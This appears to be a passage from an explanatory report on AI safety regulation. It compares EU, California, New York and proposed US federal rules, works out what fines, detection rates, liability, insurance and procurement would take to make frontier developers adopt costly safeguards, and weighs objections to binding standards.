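The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after most of the Act's other penalties took effect. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use its powers.

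### What the American laws punish

Two state laws require safety frameworks: California's SB 53, already in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January. Neither sets a level of safety that every framework must reach. Both cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, but New York allows up to $3 million for later ones.

AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes the administration's October instruction to report and fix security incidents as mandatory, but notes that the administration hadn't specified any penalties.

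Congress has produced many AI bills but no law. Eleven cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, opponents blocked a bill on reviewing AI models.

The FRONTIER Act is the best developed of the bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) describes duties that rise with the size of the developer. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the regulator could adjust. OpenAI supports the bill.

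The July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) provides for two kinds of outside check. An auditor would assess whether a large developer had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself was good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time. A developer would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody was in immediate danger.

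ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill left the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer, although the government could halt the model afterwards. ARI also objected to the bill's permanent override of state laws. Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had already narrowed that override to catastrophic risks, and Trahan's office says this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group.

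By December, Trahan had revised the bill and two stronger ones had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What a model must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | No binding federal safety standard |
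| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The government must approve it before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards that the government sets |

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Any of the three bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

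### How large must a fine be?

In the example of the company deciding whether to buy a $50 million safeguard, the safeguard fell $40 million a year short of paying for itself. Suppose a standard now requires it, and an inspector has a 20% chance each year of catching a company that goes without. If *q* is the chance of detection and *F* is the fine, both for one year, the company is better off complying when:

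*qF* > $40 million

With *q* at 20%, the inspector would take five years on average to catch the company, which would save $40 million a year. The fine must therefore exceed $200 million, or the company would pay less than it had saved.

To be effective, a fine must cost more than $40 million a year on average. The table compares this figure with the largest fines that the real laws and the July bill allow.

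| Rule | Largest fine | Average yearly cost at a 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| July version of the FRONTIER Act, a violation lasting a year | $365 million | $73 million |
| EU, a company with turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $120 million |

California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too low. It would cover only a fortieth of the shortfall even if inspectors caught every offender. The FRONTIER Act has the same limit but counts each day as a separate violation, so fines can reach $200 million after 200 days. The EU's maximum exceeds $200 million for any company with a turnover above about $6.7 billion. Google, Microsoft and Meta have turnovers many times that size.

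These are maximums, and a regulator or court may impose much less. The comparison also assumes that the company must install the safeguard. The California law requires this only if the company's own framework promised it, so a company that never made the promise would pay nothing. This is a more basic weakness than the size of the fine, because raising the limit to $200 million would give companies an even stronger reason to promise less.

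Better detection can replace some of the punishment. If evaluators inside the company raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 80%, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough. Better detection may be easier to achieve than very large fines, which courts might hesitate to impose on a company that skipped a precaution but caused no harm.

The power to block a release could matter more than either. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue from its models takes in about $1.7 billion a month. If a quarter of that is profit, and a month's delay loses the company all of it, a 20% chance of being caught and delayed costs the company about $83 million on average. That is twice the shortfall, without any fine. The true loss might be smaller, since some customers would buy a month later, or larger if they went to a competitor.

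A company could ignore an order too. PolicyRisk reports that the July bill set fines of up to $10 million for violating an emergency order to suspend a model, and prison sentences of up to ten years. The threat of prison could deter executives even if their company would treat a $10 million fine as a business expense, because they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

### Lawsuits and insurance

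Liability can have the same effect as a fine by making the company bear more of the harm. In the example, the company bore 10% of the harm. If the courts raised that share to 50%, the safeguard would break even without a regulator. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. A House Democrat has proposed a separate draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

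Liability should work fairly well for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim survives and knows whom to sue. After a catastrophe, the company would run out of money before it had paid for all the harm. Some scholars would therefore let courts award extra damages for near misses, while the company can still pay. If there are ten near misses for every accident, a company with a 1% chance of an accident each year has a 10% chance of a near miss. Damages of $2 billion for each near miss would then cost it $200 million a year on average, as much as society expects to lose from the accident itself. Thomas objects that someone would first have to define a near miss and set the damages, and that the definition would go out of date as quickly as any other rule on AI.

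Insurers could require safeguards before covering a company, but they can offer only a small reward for adopting them. Thomas reports that private insurers together cover a nuclear plant for no more than $500 million, while a single airliner is covered for $750 million to $2 billion. If an AI company had a $500 million policy, halving a 1% annual chance of disaster would save its insurer $2.5 million a year. Even if the insurer passed on all of this through a lower premium, the company would still be $37.5 million short.

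Thomas writes that insurers also failed for decades to improve computer security and succeeded only in the past several years, mostly by getting clients to take basic steps such as installing updates promptly. This suggests that insurance can improve the worst practices without doing much for the best. Some insurers may prefer to avoid AI risk altogether. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2025, and Faegre Drinker reports that Verisk is now considering exclusions for AI agents.

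Compulsory insurance would be more powerful than voluntary insurance, because a company that couldn't operate without a policy would have to meet the insurer's conditions, however small the discount for doing so. But the insurer would then be acting much like a licensing authority, and it would still have no financial stake in losses beyond the policy limit.

### The government as a customer

A government can require a safeguard in its own contracts without passing a law on AI. If a contract brought the company in the example more than $40 million a year in profit, the company would buy the safeguard to keep the contract. The safeguard would protect everyone if the company used it in all its models, but the company might install it only in the version it sold to the government.

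Like the federal government, states could do this, and Trahan's office says the July bill left their power over procurement intact. Meeting different conditions in each state would be expensive for companies, so several states might do better to adopt the same standard.

Purchasing can also weaken safety. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. Buyers have as much power to demand fewer limits as to demand more, and contract terms usually get less public scrutiny than laws.

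### The case against binding standards

Compliance costs burden small companies most. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025%. Most proposals therefore exempt small developers. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act ties its duties to substantial spending on AI research, so that smaller companies can avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

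Exempting small companies is safe only if they can't build dangerous models. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in three years. That is well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but the model would be just as dangerous. The regulator could lower the threshold, but would have to keep doing so. Hassabis would instead define frontier models by their test scores, which would cover a capable model however little computing power it took to train. But a developer wouldn't know for certain whether the rules applied until it had trained the model.

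Critics also fear that large companies will use standards to keep out competitors. Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would deter few newcomers. This is convincing for companies that plan to train such models from scratch, but less so for developers of open models. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the three companies' new body could raise a barrier to entry and make it hard for such developers to help write the rules. Users can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights, so a strict limit on jailbreaks would hurt an open developer more than a closed one. The limit is still justified if the danger is real, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shouldn't be the ones to decide that, because they sell access to their best models without publishing the weights. Hassabis would give open-source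 developers places on the board.

Another objection is that a legal standard could freeze methods that researchers ought to be improving. Europe's experience with JTC 21 shows that slow procedures are a real problem. Hassabis suggests replacing outdated tests about every three months, and FINRA's system for minor changes shows that a supervised body could do this legally. The duty to meet the standard would stay in the statute, where it should be hard to change, while the body could update the tests without amending the statute.

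Finally, a national standard might only slow down the companies that obey it. The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, and Hassabis's proposal would require tests of frontier models from every country before their release in the United States. Foreign companies that wanted European or American customers would therefore have to meet the same standard as their local rivals. Neither would cover a developer that stayed out of both markets, or stop people from downloading its model.
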